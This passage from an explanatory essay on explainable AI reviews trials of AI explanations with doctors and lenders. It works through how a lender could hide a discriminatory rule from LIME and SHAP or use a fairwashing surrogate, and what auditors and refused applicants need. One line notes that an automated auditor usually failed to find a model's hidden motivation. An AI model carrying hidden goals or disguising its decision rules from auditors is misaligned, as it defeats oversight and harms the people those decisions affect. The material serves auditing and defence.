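| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

A difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, assuming performance follows a bell curve. The difference of 0.05 in the more careful studies is not significantly different from zero. The effect also did not vary significantly with the type of explanation (attributions, similar examples or counterfactuals).

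*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). But the gain is measured against people who had no AI, and the systems that gave explanations may also have been more capable. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

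Explanations may help only people who find out afterwards whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 earlier studies, comparing how people and AI performed together with how the better of the two performed alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, joint performance was worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it was better by 0.30, though this estimate is uncertain and the true difference could be zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results.

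If feedback determines whether explanations help people, lending is a bad place to use them, because lenders take years to learn whether approved applicants repay and never learn whether refused applicants would have.

### Trials with doctors

Explanations did help in a trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three received help from GPT-4, which was either only a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only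 a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors checking the steps and catching mistakes. But GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so some radiologists received better advice. When the format didn't affect whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning had no significant effect. There were few such cases, and help mattered less in most of them, so the trial doesn't settle how much the explanation itself contributed.

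The ranked list of diagnoses, which resembles how doctors normally work, was the most misleading format. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63–80% of the time. They adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, about as often as with no explanation.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to explain its diagnoses with the visual signs that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The 76 dermatologists in the study were 79.9% accurate when they saw only the system's diagnoses and 82.7% accurate when they also saw the explanations. However, 20 of them were less accurate with the explanations. All of them saw the explanations when they viewed the same images a second time, so practice could account for some of the gain.

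Maps of influential pixels helped less in a study that the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. Perhaps doctors can use a named sign or a chain of reasoning because they know how to check it, while a highlighted region only shows them where to look. These three studies used different tasks, so they can't confirm this.

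An explanation can also make people trust wrong advice. In the 2026 experiment *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with the help of an AI system. Explanations had opposing effects on how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They reduced these mistakes by making the system more transparent, but increased them by raising people's trust in its competence and making people feel that it was responsible for the decision. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they measured trust and responsibility and did not vary them, so the evidence for the second effect is weaker than it would be if they had.

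### Hiding a rule from LIME and SHAP

Apart from the deliberately scrambled charts, the explanations in all these experiments came from researchers who had no reason to mislead. A lender accused of discrimination would have a reason. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a lender could exploit the artificial inputs that both methods rely on. Its software would apply a discriminatory rule to inputs that look like real people and a harmless rule to all others.

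Suppose a lender's software reads each applicant's income from nine documents. For real applicants the nine figures always agree. The software then works as follows:

- If the nine figures agree, it refuses everyone from a certain district and approves everyone else.
- If they differ, it approves anyone with high savings.

The model applies the first rule to every real applicant. LIME changes features independently, so its altered copies almost never have nine matching incomes. The model therefore applies the second rule to nearly all of them, and LIME's explanation shows savings as important and the district as unimportant.

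SHAP is harder to fool. Suppose half of all applicants come from the district, half have high savings, the two are unrelated, and no two people have exactly the same income. An applicant from the district with high savings is refused. An honest explanation would give the district an attribution of −0.5 and everything else zero. The usual version of SHAP reveals features in random order and fills in the rest from another applicant. It sees the effect of the district only if the district comes before all nine incomes or after all of them, which happens in 2 orders out of 10. The attributions are

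- district: 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1,
- savings: 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4,
- each income figure: about −0.09.

The district now looks hardly more important than any one income figure. With two documents instead of nine, its attribution would be −0.33, still the largest. The disguise works better when more features can reveal that an input is artificial. Slack and colleagues fooled both methods with classifiers built on the COMPAS data about defendants.

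One defence is to fill in missing features only with realistic values. The conditional version of SHAP does this, and in the example, it assigns the district its full −0.5. However, it sometimes credits features that the model ignores. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

Simpler tests avoid the problem. An investigator can take a real applicant's record and change only the district. The nine incomes still agree, so the discriminatory rule applies and the decision changes. Counting real approvals by district would reveal the rule even sooner.

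### A fair model in front of an unfair one

A lender can also mislead without touching its model, by publishing a simpler one that supposedly explains it. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this practice in *Fairwashing* (2019). Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a model's decisions closely while looking fairer than the model. The usual measure of how well such a surrogate imitates a model is

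fidelity = (cases in which the surrogate and the model agree) ÷ (all cases).

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still deceive people. Suppose a lender approves 720 of 900 majority applicants (80%) and 40 of 100 minority applicants (40%). A surrogate that makes the same decisions but approves 40 more minority applicants has an approval rate of 80% for both groups. It agrees with the real model on 960 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%. If the minority were a smaller share of applicants, hiding the same gap in approval rates would reduce fidelity even less.

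Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a surrogate tuned to look fair for the people who demanded an explanation can also look fair for later applicants, and could make other models look fair too. They conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect, and propose measuring the risk by calculating how fair and how unfair a surrogate of a given fidelity can look. In the example, another surrogate with 96% fidelity could refuse all 100 minority applicants. The gap in approval rates shown by a surrogate can therefore range from 0 to at least 80 points when the true gap is 40, so a regulator learns almost nothing about the lender's fairness from the surrogate.

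### What an auditor needs

Both deceptions work on an auditor who has to accept what the lender provides. To measure the gap in approval rates, the auditor needs the real decisions and the applicants' group membership. To run paired tests, the auditor needs to be able to submit applications to the model without the lender recognising them as tests. Otherwise the lender can apply a harmless rule to those applications, as it does to LIME's queries. To prevent this, the auditor can mix test applications with ordinary ones or run a copy of the model out of the lender's reach.

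The lender could still hand over the wrong copy. An auditor can check this by running the copy on past applications and comparing the results with the decisions people received. If the copy is the surrogate with 96% fidelity, a random sample of 100 past decisions will contain at least one mismatch with a probability of

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The records have to be genuine, so it helps to collect some decisions from the applicants themselves.

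Anyone with access to the code and parameters could immediately read the rule about nine documents. Such access helps less with a neural network. Even with the best tools, the automated auditor in Anthropic's game usually failed to identify a hidden motivation. For detecting discrimination in lending, records and undetectable tests are probably more useful than the parameters, although an auditor looking for rare behaviour that no test triggers would want the parameters as well.

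### Disputing a decision

A person refused because of a model's output has far less access to the model than an auditor does. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. The court suggested that it might be adequate to tell people how a change in their data would have changed the result.

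This is a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in 2017. It describes a small change to the inputs that would reverse the decision:

find x′ with the lowest cost of changing x to x′ such that score(x′) ≥ 50.

For applicant A, who scored 48, one such explanation is "10 more top-ups". It is true and easy to act on, and A doesn't need to understand the formula. But it explains very little of the model, because A learns nothing about the weight of income or savings, or whether top-ups should count at all.

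Many counterfactuals are usually true at once. A would also have been approved with 4 more points of income or 7 more of savings, and the lender decides which to mention. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to that group, or it could say instead that they would have got it with double the income. An applicant who hears only about income has no reason to suspect discrimination and loses the chance to contest it.

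What a person has to know depends on the grounds for the dispute.

| Grounds | What the person has to know |
|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The values the lender used |
| The model uses something it shouldn't | Every input that can affect the decision |
| The model doesn't work for people like them | Whom it was tested on, and its error rate for that group |
| The lender treats their group worse | Decisions for many other people |

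Suppose A's income is really 44, but the lender recorded it as 40. The correct score is 22 + 18 + 10 = 50, so A should have been approved. The advice about top-ups would cost A money and leave the mistake in place, while a list of the recorded values would let A find it. A refused customer with a phone contract and a score of 47 could be told to buy 15 points of prepaid credit. This would get the customer approved, but their real complaint is that the model treats having no prepaid phone as a sign of low income.

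Individuals can check their own data, but they can't compare approval rates across groups. That requires a regulator, an auditor or many applicants who pool their results. A complaint can also succeed only if someone at the lender can overrule the model. The experiments with apartment prices suggest that this person should read the file before looking at the score.

Counterfactual advice is useful only while the rule stays the same. If the lender raises its threshold to 53 after A buys enough phone credit to gain ten points, A will be refused again, three points short. A lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.
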